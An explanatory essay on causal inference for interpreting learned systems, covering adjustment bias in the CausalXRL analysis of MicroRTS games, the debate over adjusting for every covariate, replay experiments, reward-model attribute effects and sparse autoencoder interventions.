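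Holding a collider fixed causes the opposite error. Suppose the second barracks has no effect on red's Heavy soldiers, but Heavy soldiers kill Ranged ones. The number of Ranged soldiers then depends on both the second barracks and the number of Heavy soldiers.

| Second barracks? | Red has a Heavy soldier? | Games | Many Ranged soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 50 | 45 |
| yes | yes | 50 | 25 |
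| no | no | 50 | 25 |
| no | yes | 50 | 5 |

Red has a Heavy soldier in half of the games with the second barracks and half of those without it, so the raw comparison correctly gives zero. But among games with many Ranged soldiers, red has a Heavy in 25 of the 70 with the second barracks (0.36) and 5 of the 30 without it (0.17). Among games with few Ranged soldiers, red has one in 25 of 30 (0.83) and 45 of 70 (0.64). The difference is 0.19 in both groups, so the second barracks appears to make red more likely to have a Heavy. This happens because an agent that has many Ranged soldiers with only one barracks has probably not met a Heavy.

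### M-bias, recalculated

A covariate can cause this problem even if it comes before the treatment. In the M-bias example from Gorbach and colleagues, the hidden causes U₁ and U₂ are independent, and they equal 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The covariate C is 1 if U₁ and U₂ differ and 0 if they match. A unit receives the treatment A with probability 0.9 if U₁ is 1 and 0.1 if U₁ is 0. If U₂ is 0, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 with treatment and 0.1 without. If U₂ is 1, it is 0.1 with treatment and 0.9 without.

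The true effect follows from the probabilities of U₂:

E[Y(1)] = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

E[Y(0)] = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42

The effect is therefore +0.16. The raw comparison also gives this value, because the treatment depends only on U₁, which is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The following table splits the units by C.

| C | Treated? | Share of all units | Chance that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
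| 1 | yes | 0.34 | 0.862 |
| 1 | no | 0.18 | 0.740 |
| 0 | yes | 0.24 | 0.180 |
| 0 | no | 0.24 | 0.180 |

C is 1 for 52 percent of units, so the adjusted estimate is

0.52 × (0.862 − 0.740) + 0.48 × (0.180 − 0.180) ≈ +0.06

When C = 1, the coins differ. A treated unit probably has U₁ = 1 and therefore U₂ = 0, which makes treatment the better option for it. An untreated unit probably has U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, which makes no treatment the better option. Both groups do well, so comparing them understates the effect of treatment, giving 0.12 when the true effect among all units with C = 1 is 0.31.

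Gorbach and colleagues print the two results as −0.16 and −0.06, but the minus signs appear to be a slip, because the probabilities they give lead to positive values for both. Their printed formula also subtracts the treated units' chance that Y = 0 when it should subtract the untreated units' chance that Y = 1. These slips do not affect their point, since adjusting for C still removes about 60 percent of the effect.

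In some cases no choice of covariates works. Gorbach and colleagues describe one in which C₁ affects C₂ and C₂ affects the treatment. One hidden cause affects both C₁ and the treatment, and another affects both C₁ and the outcome. If the analyst adjusts for neither covariate, C₁ and C₂ connect the treatment to the hidden cause of the outcome. Adjusting for either one links the two hidden causes. But someone who knows the graph can still calculate the effect by fixing C₂ at any value c₂:

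P(Y(a) = y) = Σ P(y | c₁, c₂, a) P(a | c₁, c₂) P(c₁) ÷ Σ P(a | c₁, c₂) P(c₁)

Both sums run over the values of C₁. The formula first calculates what would happen if someone set C₂ to c₂, which breaks its link with C₁, and then compares treatments in that imagined population. C₂ is called a trapdoor variable. In a Finnish study of how education affects income, which Gorbach and colleagues cite, it is the average grade in primary school. Ignorability fails here for every set of covariates, so an analyst who required it would wrongly conclude that the effect could not be calculated from the data.

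### The dispute over adjusting for everything

CausalXRL holds fixed every feature except the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians have argued about the similar rule of adjusting for every available covariate that precedes the treatment.

In 2008 Ian Shrier asked Rubin, in *Statistics in Medicine*, whether adjusting with propensity scores could increase bias. Pearl's *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (2009) gives a hostile account of what followed. Rubin eventually replied that not conditioning on some observed covariates was "nonscientific ad hockery". He thought the Bayesian approach required researchers to use everything they had observed. He also thought M-bias was extremely rare.

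Pearl replies that Bayesians do not have to condition on a variable if they know that doing so would take them further from the quantity they want. Researchers already apply this principle when they do not condition on mediators. Pearl also argues that M-bias does not depend on the probabilities having particular values. If two coin tosses are independent and a bell's ringing depends on both, learning whether the bell rang makes the tosses dependent.

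Pearl's best-known example comes from work on the US tobacco litigation, where Rubin adjusted for whether people wore seat belts. Wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung disease, but it reflects attitudes to social norms, which may affect smoking, and attitudes to health, which may affect lung disease. Pearl concedes that a pure M-structure like this may be rare, but expects many covariates to contain a local version of one.

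Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated how large the bias is when all the relationships are linear. Let a and b be the strengths with which one hidden cause affects the treatment and the covariate, and c and d the strengths with which the other affects the covariate and the outcome. With every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and a true effect of zero, adjusting gives a bias of

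−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

The product of four numbers below 1 is usually tiny.

| Value of a, b, c and d | Bias from adjusting |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.0016 |
| 0.3 | −0.0082 |
| 0.5 | −0.067 |
| 0.7 | −0.32 |

Ding and Miratrix give the first two results, and the others follow from their formula. They also consider a covariate that is itself a confounder, so that omitting it causes bias too. With all six strengths at 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. In the seat-belt example, they expect the two attitudes to be correlated, since income and family background affect both, and adjusting usually helps when they are. They conclude that, except in extreme cases, adjusting for everything that precedes the treatment is reasonable in linear systems.

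Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepts Ding and Miratrix's calculations but thinks the calculations show that indiscriminate adjustment is likely to cause appreciable bias. Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, examines a wider range of cases and finds some in which adjusting and not adjusting carry equal risks. Ding and Miratrix (2015), in *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, agree that M-bias is likely to be large in nearly deterministic systems, but say such systems are fairly rare in the social sciences.

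That reply is much less reassuring for games. MicroRTS follows fixed rules, and trained agents are often predictable. Ding and Miratrix also mention Andrew Gelman's view that exact independence hardly ever occurs in social science, which would make pure M-structures rare there. Exact independence can occur in games, however. If both players choose partly at random, their random choices are independent until the armies meet, and the number of survivors then depends on both.

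Ding and Miratrix's general advice is still sensible when the alternative is to leave out a strong confounder, but it does not justify adjusting for everything in a game without considering how each feature arises. Pearl (2012), in *Judea Pearl on Potential Outcomes*, complains that researchers who avoid graphs make assumptions whose plausibility they cannot judge. That criticism applies to CausalXRL, which justifies ignorability for 182 pairs with a single remark that the features include all relevant state variables.

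### Each feature in turn as the treatment

Most studies have one treatment, and the researchers choose covariates to suit it. CausalXRL treats each feature in turn as the treatment. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* that this normally requires knowing the causal graph.

In a game version of their example, workers affect both barracks and Light soldiers, and barracks also affect Light soldiers. When barracks are the treatment, workers are a confounder, so holding workers fixed gives the total effect of barracks. When workers are the treatment, barracks are a mediator, so the same calculation, now holding barracks fixed, gives only a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of adding workers while keeping the number of barracks constant. An analyst who does not know whether workers affect barracks or the reverse cannot tell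 which estimate is a total effect and which is a controlled direct effect.

Li and colleagues replace the full graph with two conditions. The features must include all the direct causes of the outcome, and the outcome must not affect any of the features. If wine quality is the outcome, for example, price cannot be one of the features, because quality affects price. Under these conditions, and their more technical assumptions, the controlled direct effect of feature X₁ is

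P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 1, other features) − P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 0, other features)

This is true whichever way the arrows between the features point. If X₁ affects the outcome only through other features, the difference is zero. Hidden variables cause a problem only if they affect the outcome directly. In simulations that met the conditions, ordinary predictive models estimated effects about as accurately as specialised causal methods.

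The two conditions are much weaker than assuming a full graph, but they are still assumptions about causal structure. They guarantee only that the method can identify direct effects, so the results can show which arrows belong in a graph but not the total effect of changing a feature.

Medical researchers make a related mistake when they treat every coefficient in a regression as the same kind of effect. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake after the table where these coefficients often appear. In their example, a regression predicts strokes from HIV infection, smoking and age. Age affects smoking, and both affect the risk of infection. The coefficient for HIV represents its total effect, but the coefficient for smoking excludes any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. The coefficient for age excludes any effect that works through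 smoking or HIV.

An unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and strokes can make matters worse. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because holding smoking fixed blocks the factor's only link with HIV. But the smoking coefficient is now confounded, and the age coefficient is also wrong because smoking is a collider between age and the hidden factor. Westreich and Greenland recommend a separate model for each effect, with covariates chosen for that effect. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, a more recent discussion of the fallacy, explains that a single model cannot tailor the covariates this way because it applies the same adjustments to every variable.

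CausalXRL follows the recommendation only nominally. It fits a separate BART model for each pair, but each model's inputs are the treatment and every other feature except the outcome. The 13 models for a given outcome therefore have the same inputs and the same target, and differ only in BART's random draws. Fitting 14 models instead of 182 would give essentially the same graph. In practice, CausalXRL estimates 13 effects from one regression, as in the studies that Westreich and Greenland criticise.

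### What time order contributes

CausalXRL has a good answer to many of these objections, because it takes the treatment and covariates from one record and the outcome is the change that follows. A Ranged soldier that a barracks produces after the record is not among the covariates, so the analyst does not hold it fixed. The next change in red's Heavy soldiers also cannot affect the current number of Ranged soldiers, so time order guarantees Li and colleagues' condition that the outcome affects none of the features.

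It also removes the contradiction described at the start, because "Light soldiers now" and "the next change in Light soldiers" are different variables. Barracks can affect later Light soldiers, and Light soldiers can affect later barracks.

These assumptions are equivalent to a graph with the current features in one column and their next changes in another. Any feature may have an arrow to any change, but the changes have no arrows to one another, and no hidden variable affects both a feature and a change. CausalXRL starts from this structure and uses the data to decide which arrows to keep. The claim that it needs no graph is best understood to mean that nobody has to rule out particular arrows beforehand.

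### Comparison with Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger proposed a similar use of time order in 1969. In Granger's definition, X causes Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what all other past information allows:

P(next Y | the whole past) ≠ P(next Y | the whole past except X)

Nobody can use all past information, so researchers use whatever they have measured. If something relevant is missing, a variable can look like a cause when it isn't one. For example, a falling barometer helps predict a storm if the data leave out the air pressure itself, but moving the barometer's needle would not cause a storm.

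Granger's scheme always includes the past of Y in the information it uses. Zhang and colleagues leave out even the outcome feature's present value, which can produce a false arrow of the kind they highlight. Suppose red has one Heavy soldier in half of 200 states and none in the others. Any Heavy soldier has a 0.2 chance of dying before the next record, whatever blue does, and no new ones appear. Blue tends to build Ranged soldiers when it sees a Heavy one.

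| Red has a Heavy now? | Blue has Ranged? | States | Expected change in red Heavy, per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | −0.2 |
| yes | no | 20 | −0.2 |
| no | yes | 20 | 0 |
| no | no | 80 | 0 |

The average change is −0.16 across the 100 states with Ranged soldiers and −0.04 across the 100 without them. The apparent effect is therefore −0.12, which would put a negative arrow from blue Ranged to red Heavy. Holding the present number of Heavy soldiers fixed gives the correct effect, zero. The published arrow may still be real, since Ranged soldiers do kill Heavy ones in MicroRTS, but its strength could partly reflect this bias. The bias is easy to remove because the table already includes the present number of Heavy soldiers.

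Some methods for time series hold fixed every other measured variable over a stretch of the past. This is known as full conditioning. It can identify the direct arrows between time steps if:

- the data include every relevant variable;
- no variable affects another within a single time step;
- the future depends on the past only through the stretch that the analyst holds fixed, which for CausalXRL means the present record.

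Overlap must also hold, and effects must not cancel out. Under these conditions, an analyst can justify the arrows without an expert's graph. Yu and colleagues use the same reasoning in their causal world model.

### Do the game records meet the conditions?

The complete state of a MicroRTS game comes close to meeting these conditions, unless the opponent program keeps a record of earlier moves outside the game state. But the published features are mainly counts, which leave out health and current actions.

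Missing health values can cause the method to credit the wrong feature. A Heavy soldier can absorb 4 points of damage, and Ranged soldiers and workers each do 1 point per attack. Suppose a Ranged soldier hits a Heavy three times and then dies, and a worker lands the fourth hit. The Ranged soldier's death creates a new record with one fewer Ranged soldier, so the record before the Heavy's death no longer includes the soldier that did most of the damage.

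Leaving current actions out of the record causes a similar problem. A barracks that has almost finished producing a Heavy soldier looks the same in the counts as an idle one, so the next change depends on more than the present counts. Adding earlier counts would recover some of the missing information, such as how long ago the barracks produced its last soldier. But the game program already stores the current action, so recording it directly would be better.

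The condition about effects within a time step fares better. CausalXRL stores a record whenever some feature changes, so all the counts are constant from one record until the moment of the next. One count's change therefore can't affect another's before the method stores it, unless both occur in the same game step. (Elapsed time is also a feature and changes at every step, so it presumably does not count as a change for this purpose.)

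But storing only the moments of change selects the data on a collider, since whether anything changes depends on many features at once. This can bias the estimated effects, which explains why a barracks appeared to slow the production of workers in the earlier example.

Gorbach and colleagues describe a medical study of whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. It had the same kind of selection, because it included only children whose mothers did not have diabetes. A mother's social circumstances may affect both her own diabetes and premature birth, while her genes may affect both her own diabetes and her child's. Restricting the study to mothers without diabetes can therefore link premature birth to the child's diabetes through these two hidden causes.

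Recording the game every 100 steps would avoid selecting records by whether something changed, but it would allow features to affect one another within an interval. For example, a barracks completed early in the interval could produce a soldier that killed an enemy before the next record. Recording every step would largely avoid both problems, but most records would contain no change, and the effect of a barracks over one step would be tiny and hard to estimate.

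### One-step effects and long-run effects

Even if every arrow were correct, a chain of arrows would not give the long-run effect, because each arrow describes only the change before the next record. Zhang and colleagues interpret the chain from blue barracks to blue Ranged to red Heavy as a promising strategy, but a strategy plays out over many records.

Suppose an extra barracks adds 0.2 Ranged soldiers per record, each extra Ranged soldier removes 0.3 red Heavy soldiers per record, and red responds to the barracks itself by building 0.05 more Heavy soldiers per record. If these effects are the same in every state and the barracks survives, the differences from a game without the extra barracks are as follows.

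| Records later | Extra blue Ranged | Extra red Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.16 |

For example, the last figure is −0.03 + 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.16. The arrow from barracks to red Heavy is correctly positive because a barracks first increases the number of Heavy soldiers, but after four records it has reduced that number. Multiplying the two arrows in the chain gives 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06, which is not the total effect at any point in the table.

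A real game is less regular. Both players react to what has happened, so blue may stop building Ranged soldiers once it has enough, or red may attack the new barracks. Position also matters, because the average effect of −0.3 might come mostly from Ranged soldiers already near the enemy. A new soldier starts beside the barracks and may do nothing for many records, so repeating the one-step calculation would overstate its early effect. Small errors in each step can also build up when an analyst applies the same model repeatedly.

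An analyst can estimate the long-run effect directly by using the current number of barracks as the treatment, the other current features, including the number of red Heavy soldiers, as covariates, and the number of red Heavy soldiers 200 steps later as the outcome. Nothing in between would be held fixed, so the result would be the total effect over that period, including both players' reactions. The estimate would still need ignorability and overlap for the state in which the treatment occurs. An arrow based on it would no longer show whether the barracks affected red directly or through the soldiers they produced.

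## Can the learned system be experimented on instead?

An analyst can run a program twice from the same starting point, whereas a patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it. Suppose a policy network assigns a probability of 0.6 to building a Ranged soldier in some stored state. The analyst removes one enemy worker from the state and runs the network again. If the probability is still 0.6, that worker has no effect on this choice in this state, even if enemy workers and Ranged soldiers are strongly correlated in the records.

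If a model computes its output f(t, v) from one input t and all its other inputs v, then

Y(1) = f(1, v) and Y(0) = f(0, v)

The analyst can compute both potential outcomes, so none are missing from the table. Ignorability is not a concern either, because the analyst sets the treatment. If the output involves random draws, the analyst can run each version many times and compare the averages.

The usefulness of experimenting on the learned system depends on the question. Changing an input is easy, but editing an attribute of a text or a feature of a game may change other things too.

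| Question | What the analyst edits | What the analyst still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| How does an input affect the model's output? | One input | The edited input resembles those the model normally receives |
| How does a high-level attribute affect the output? | A whole text or image | The edit changes only that attribute, or its side effects cancel out |
| How do features of the agent's world affect one another? | A saved state of the world | The edit matches the treatment of interest, and the simulation matches the play to be explained |

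### Inputs and outputs

Early work on explaining models with potential outcomes relied on recorded inputs and outputs, even though the model was available. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) used each input in turn as the treatment, the other inputs as covariates and the model's output as the outcome. They applied six weighting methods to a list of inputs and outputs, and did not need access to the model's internal workings. An earlier method had needed that access to translate a neural network into a structural causal model.

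They warn that nobody can verify ignorability from such data. But here it holds automatically if the model is deterministic and the covariates include all its other inputs. Among cases with the same v, the potential outcome f(1, v) is a single number, so it can't depend on which treatment a case received. The overlap assumption is more likely to fail.

Khademi and Honavar's first test reused a network with 12 inputs from the earlier study that had translated networks into structural causal models. The first three inputs were all close to 1 in one class and all close to −1 in the other, and the other nine were noise. Khademi and Honavar recorded the network's class predictions for 1,000 cases. All six methods found clear effects for the first three inputs, but the estimates for the first one ranged from 0.62 to 2.53. The data contained almost no cases in which one of the three was near 1 and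 another near −1, so there was little basis for dividing the effect among those inputs.

Khademi and Honavar report that every method correctly found no effect for the nine noise inputs, but in their results four of the six methods gave one of these, the twelfth input, a p-value of 0.04, below their threshold of 0.05. This may be chance, since nine independent tests at that threshold produce at least one false positive 37 percent of the time. Or the trained network may really respond slightly to the twelfth input. Changing that input and running the network again would show whether it does.

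The test on Parkinson's disease shows a more serious lack of overlap. The network predicted the severity of the disease from age, gender and 16 voice measurements. The six methods gave estimates between 15.2 and 16.8 for age, but between −4,804 and 23,826 for RAP, a measure of pitch variation. In five of the six methods, the estimate for a related measure, DDP, was nearly equal in size to that for RAP but had the opposite sign. This typically happens when two inputs contain almost the same information.

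Khademi and Honavar recommend trusting the effects that the methods agree on. A more direct solution is to change RAP alone and run the network again. But if RAP and DDP always move together in real recordings, the edited input doesn't match any real voice. The change in the network's output is still a real effect, but it may reveal little about how the network responds to recordings of actual patients.

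Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, define the effect of an input by an ideal experiment that changes that input while holding all the others fixed. They prove that estimating this effect from recorded data requires only the direct causes of the output, not a full causal graph. Anyone who can run the model can carry out the experiment, although they call it hypothetical.

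### Features that are not inputs

An image classifier takes pixels as input, but the effect of a single pixel is rarely interesting. People want to know whether the classifier responds to features such as the shape of a bird's beak or fluid in a patient's lung. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) took such features from human annotations of the images and used causal discovery to find which of them affect the prediction.

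Annotations leave out much of what is in an image, so hidden confounders are likely. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays responds to image quality, and radiologists also record fluid more often in blurred images. Fluid will then be correlated with the prediction even if the classifier ignores it. Sani and colleagues therefore used FCI, a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. They ruled out in advance only arrows from the prediction to the image's features. In the resulting graph, an ordinary arrow from a feature to the prediction means the feature causes the prediction, while a circle at the feature's end of the line means hidden confounding may explain the link.

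This method is more cautious than CausalXRL, which cannot mark a link as possibly confounded, but it leaves some links undecided. It still assumes faithfulness, that there are no loops, and that no feature completely determines another. Sani and colleagues mention that machine learning researchers can sometimes simulate interventions directly, which may be more informative, but their own method uses only observational data. For the X-ray classifier, an intervention would require adding fluid to an image without changing anything else.

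### Inputs that affect one another

Even complete control of a model doesn't settle every question about its inputs. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, give the example of a video channel that copies another channel's videos. Suppose a model is given the content of both the original and the copy, which are always identical, but uses only the copy to predict revenue. Editing the original while holding the copy fixed will not change the prediction. In the world, however, a different original would have led to a different copy, which would have changed the prediction. Gao and Zhao think the original deserves all the credit.

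They propose a measure of how much an input matters, based on the idea of comparing twins who share an environment but not their genes. For inputs that don't affect one another, the analyst replaces the input with a fresh random draw, keeps the rest, and measures how much the output changes:

explainability of W₁ = Var(Y(W₁, W₂) − Y(W₁′, W₂)) ÷ (2 × Var(Y))

Here W₁′ is the fresh draw. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If Y = W₁ + W₂, the change in the output has variance 2 and Y has variance 2, so the explainability of W₁ is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. If Y = W₁ × W₂, the change still has variance 2, but Y has variance 1, so the explainability is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. By symmetry, W₂ has the same explainability as W₁ in each case. The two values add up to 2 for the product because each input matters only in combination with the other.

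An analyst can compute this measure by rerunning the model. If the inputs affect one another, as in the example of the copied video, the analyst also needs a causal graph of the inputs. Rerunning the model does not reveal this graph, because it describes the world that produces the inputs. Even with the graph, the data generally determine only a range of values for the measure unless the analyst makes a further assumption about how the potential outcomes vary together.

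### Attributes of a text

An analyst cannot change an attribute such as politeness or length on its own, because it is not a separate input to the model. A friendlier version of an answer will usually contain different words and may be longer, more confident or better punctuated. Any of these differences could change the model's output.

Reward models score answers and help developers train language models. A developer may want to know whether a reward model favours long answers because they are long. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers won't show this, because the long ones may also be more accurate. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model, GPT-4o, to change only the attribute of interest in each answer. GPT-4o usually made other changes as well, such as correcting typos.

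Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The first rewrite removes the attribute and the second restores it, so both versions have been through the rewriter. For a text that has the attribute to begin with,

estimated effect = score after two rewrites − score after one rewrite

In one test, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should make almost no difference to a review's score. One such review, with typos in 30 percent of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the initial vowel, but comparing the two rewrites gives 0.

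The method relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the reward model must simply add their effect to that of everything else:

score = a(W, Z) + b(U)

W is the attribute, Z is whatever the rewriter leaves unchanged, such as the topic, and U is whatever it may change by accident, such as typos. The two rewrites have scores a(1, Z) + b(U₂) and a(0, Z) + b(U₁). If U₁ and U₂ come from the same distribution, the b terms cancel on average when we subtract the second score from the first, leaving the effect of the attribute, a(1, Z) − a(0, Z).

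Either assumption can fail. Suppose GPT-4o adds bullet points to 80 percent of the answers it lengthens but 20 percent of those it shortens, and bullet points raise the score by 0.3. The estimated effect of length will then be too high by 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18, and a second rewrite doesn't correct this.

Where the right answer was known, the method worked well. In the vowel test, its estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimates from the raw comparison and a single rewrite grew more wrong. They also tested a classifier of positive and negative reviews, which should not respond to length. They varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50 to 100 percent and made the opposite change for negative ones. The raw comparison showed a growing effect of length, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

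For several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave a much smaller effect of length than the raw comparison. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of how people measured it. Averaged over the eight randomly chosen examples they print, the effect of greater length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two, on a scale where most scores are around 0.1. Eight examples are far too few to estimate the effect, but in this sample most of the apparent benefit of length came from the rewriting itself.

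The experiment is cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Deciding what the attribute means is harder, since the wording of the instruction determines which version of the treatment the analyst tests. Some texts have no clear value of the attribute. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse it, it produced a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Effects on a reward model's scores also don't show how much a language model trained on those scores would change.

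### When nobody has named the attribute

RATE needs an analyst to choose an attribute. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) instead searches for the attribute that matters most. In its main example, the treatment is a university course's description and the outcome is the number of students who enrol. Almost no description appears twice, so the overlap condition fails for individual descriptions. Also, the effect of giving every course the same description would not be useful to know.

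Instead, they give each description a score between ε and 1 − ε for how strongly it shows some feature, such as formality. Turning the feature on means drawing descriptions in proportion to their scores, and turning it off means drawing them in proportion to 1 minus their scores. Suppose two descriptions are equally common among similar courses. The formal one has a score of 0.9 and would attract 30 students, while the informal one has a score of 0.1 and would attract 50. Then

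feature on: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 = 32 students

feature off: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 48 students

The effect of formality is −16. Both descriptions have a positive probability either way, so the definition includes overlap. The algorithm looks for the scoring function with the largest effect. It can restrict the search to style, because an instructor can make a description less formal but can't turn a statistics course into organic chemistry.

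The students' decisions can't be rerun, so this method still needs the covariates to account for why some courses have livelier descriptions. Searching for the largest effect tends to exaggerate it, so the analyst should search in one half of the data and estimate the effect in the other, as with CausalXRL's clusters. If the outcome were a reward model's score instead of enrolment, the analyst could test the feature directly by rewriting texts and scoring them again.

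### Features inside a network

Researchers also experiment on a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output, by replacing some of these numbers during a run and observing how the output changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often make causal claims that their evidence doesn't support. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activity in some layer predicts refusal, this shows only that the layer contains information about refusal, since an earlier layer could affect both the activity and the refusal. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity causally affects refusal on the tested prompts. But the model may have other mechanisms for refusing, and the result may not hold for new attempts to get round the refusal.

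Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims about a particular prompt as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their view is too pessimistic for claims about a specific edit to a deterministic network, because the analyst can rerun the same prompt with the edit. It is fair for claims about concepts, because the rerun shows what happens if certain numbers change, but not whether those numbers represent, for example, the model's concept of harm.

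Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding such concepts, are small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. They often choose features whose activity correlates with some behaviour, then try to change the behaviour by strengthening a feature or setting it to zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that the correlations are a poor guide to the effects of these interventions.

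A simple case from their paper shows why. Two numbers inside a network are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first number gives a slope of 1, but changing the first number alone has no effect. The two numbers never differ in the records, so this is another failure of overlap. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared small groups of similar prompts. Typically, almost all of an intervention lay in directions in which the network's activity had not varied within the group.

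Guo and colleagues tested autoencoders for four language models on tasks such as naming a country's capital. To predict the effect of an intervention, they used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each internal number. This requires one extra backward pass per prompt. When they set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases where there was one. Predictions based on regression were right in 17 to 35 percent. The regression scored below 50 percent partly because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The regression also used only the activity at the last position of the prompt, where many of the features were never active.

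The gradient remained a good guide to the effect of strengthening a feature by as much as its highest observed activity. At five times that amount, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features, so large interventions have to be run rather than estimated from the gradient.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied a toy model whose true features were known. An autoencoder counts as having recovered a true feature if one of its own features points in nearly the same direction. Bal checked whether this matching feature was ever active when the true one was present. In a good autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matches never were, compared with 17 of 22 in a deliberately poor one. According to the abstract, these 17 had passed the usual similarity test, but only one that did is mentioned in the detailed results. In a later run with stricter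 controls, 18 features passed the test in the poor autoencoder, and 3 of them were never active. Bal used a looser test for the language model GPT-2 small. Of 83 concepts, 7 passed, and one of those had a match that was never active. These numbers are small and come from very few autoencoders.

The failures in the good autoencoder show how much the answer can depend on the type of intervention. The toy model sometimes stored two features in opposite directions along the same line. The autoencoder learned one feature for the line, which became active for only one of the directions. For the other direction, the learned feature was already zero, so setting it to zero changed nothing. But forcing it to a negative value raised one true feature stored in that direction about 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. An analyst who only removed features would miss this strong and precise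 effect.

### Replaying a game

CausalXRL's arrows connect features of a game, such as blue Ranged soldiers and red Heavy soldiers. Neither is the output of a network, so the analyst has to rerun the whole game, including both players. To test the arrow from blue Ranged to red Heavy, an analyst could do the following:

1. Choose a saved state at random from the recorded games and make two copies.
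2. Add a blue Ranged soldier to one copy, on a square chosen at random from the empty squares next to the barracks.
3. Let both players continue from each copy for a fixed number of steps.
4. Subtract the number of red Heavy soldiers in the unedited copy from the number in the edited one.
5. Repeat with many states and average the differences.

If the game and both players are deterministic, step 4 gives the exact individual effect for that state and that square. Otherwise the analyst can replay each copy several times. Ignorability holds because the analyst adds the soldier regardless of the position, and every chosen state appears both with and without the added soldier.

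Suppose the analyst uses 900 states from separate games, and the differences average −0.30 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5 / √900 = 0.05, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.20. The extra soldier clearly reduces the number of red Heavy soldiers on average. If CausalXRL had drawn this arrow because of confounding alone, the average would have been close to zero.

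Zhang and colleagues ran one similar simulation, the game in which the agent produced more Heavy soldiers, but one game isn't enough to calculate an average or a margin of error.

Testing all 182 ordered pairs among 14 editable features takes only 14 kinds of edit, because each replay records every feature. All the edited replays can be compared with the same unedited ones. With 900 states and 200 steps per replay, this comes to 15 × 900 = 13,500 replays, or 2.7 million steps. The analyst should also test pairs without an arrow, because testing only the arrows can reveal false ones but not missing ones.

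The length of the replay determines what the experiment measures. A fair test of one of CausalXRL's one-step arrows needs a short replay, while a 200-step replay gives the total effect over that time. An analyst can also measure how much of an effect depends on the agent's reaction. For example, the program could add a red Heavy soldier to the game but hide it from the blue agent's network. Comparing this replay with one in which the agent can see the extra soldier would show how much the agent's response to seeing it contributes.

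### Choosing the edit

The analyst still has to choose a version of the treatment, and different edits answer different questions.

| Edit | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Add a Ranged soldier for free | The effect of having one more soldier |
| Add one and deduct 2 resources | The effect of the soldier together with its price |
| Make the agent order a Ranged soldier | The effect of the decision, including the time it takes |
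| Remove an existing Ranged soldier | The effect of a soldier the agent already has, wherever it stands |

The first edit is closest to an arrow in CausalXRL's graph because it leaves all the other counts unchanged, while the third is closest to the advice a player might take from the graph. Adding and removing a soldier could give quite different results, because the added soldier and the removed one usually stand in different places.

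Edits can also create positions that never arise in play. For example, a Ranged soldier added in the first few steps of a game would exist before any barracks could have produced it. The agent's network was not trained on such positions and may respond to them erratically. The measured effect would be real but would not explain how the agent normally plays. Making the agent order a soldier avoids impossible positions, though it may still lead to ones that this agent would never reach. Small edits to ordinary states are safer than large ones, and an analyst can check them by training a classifier to distinguish edited states from recorded ones. If the classifier is nearly always right, the edited states are unlike those in normal play.

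Restoring a saved state may also be difficult. If the opponent's program remembers earlier moves, the analyst has to save its memory along with the map. The analyst can check for missing memory by replaying some unedited states, after also restoring the random number generator, and comparing them with the original games. As with CausalXRL's arrows, the results apply only to the opponent in the games.

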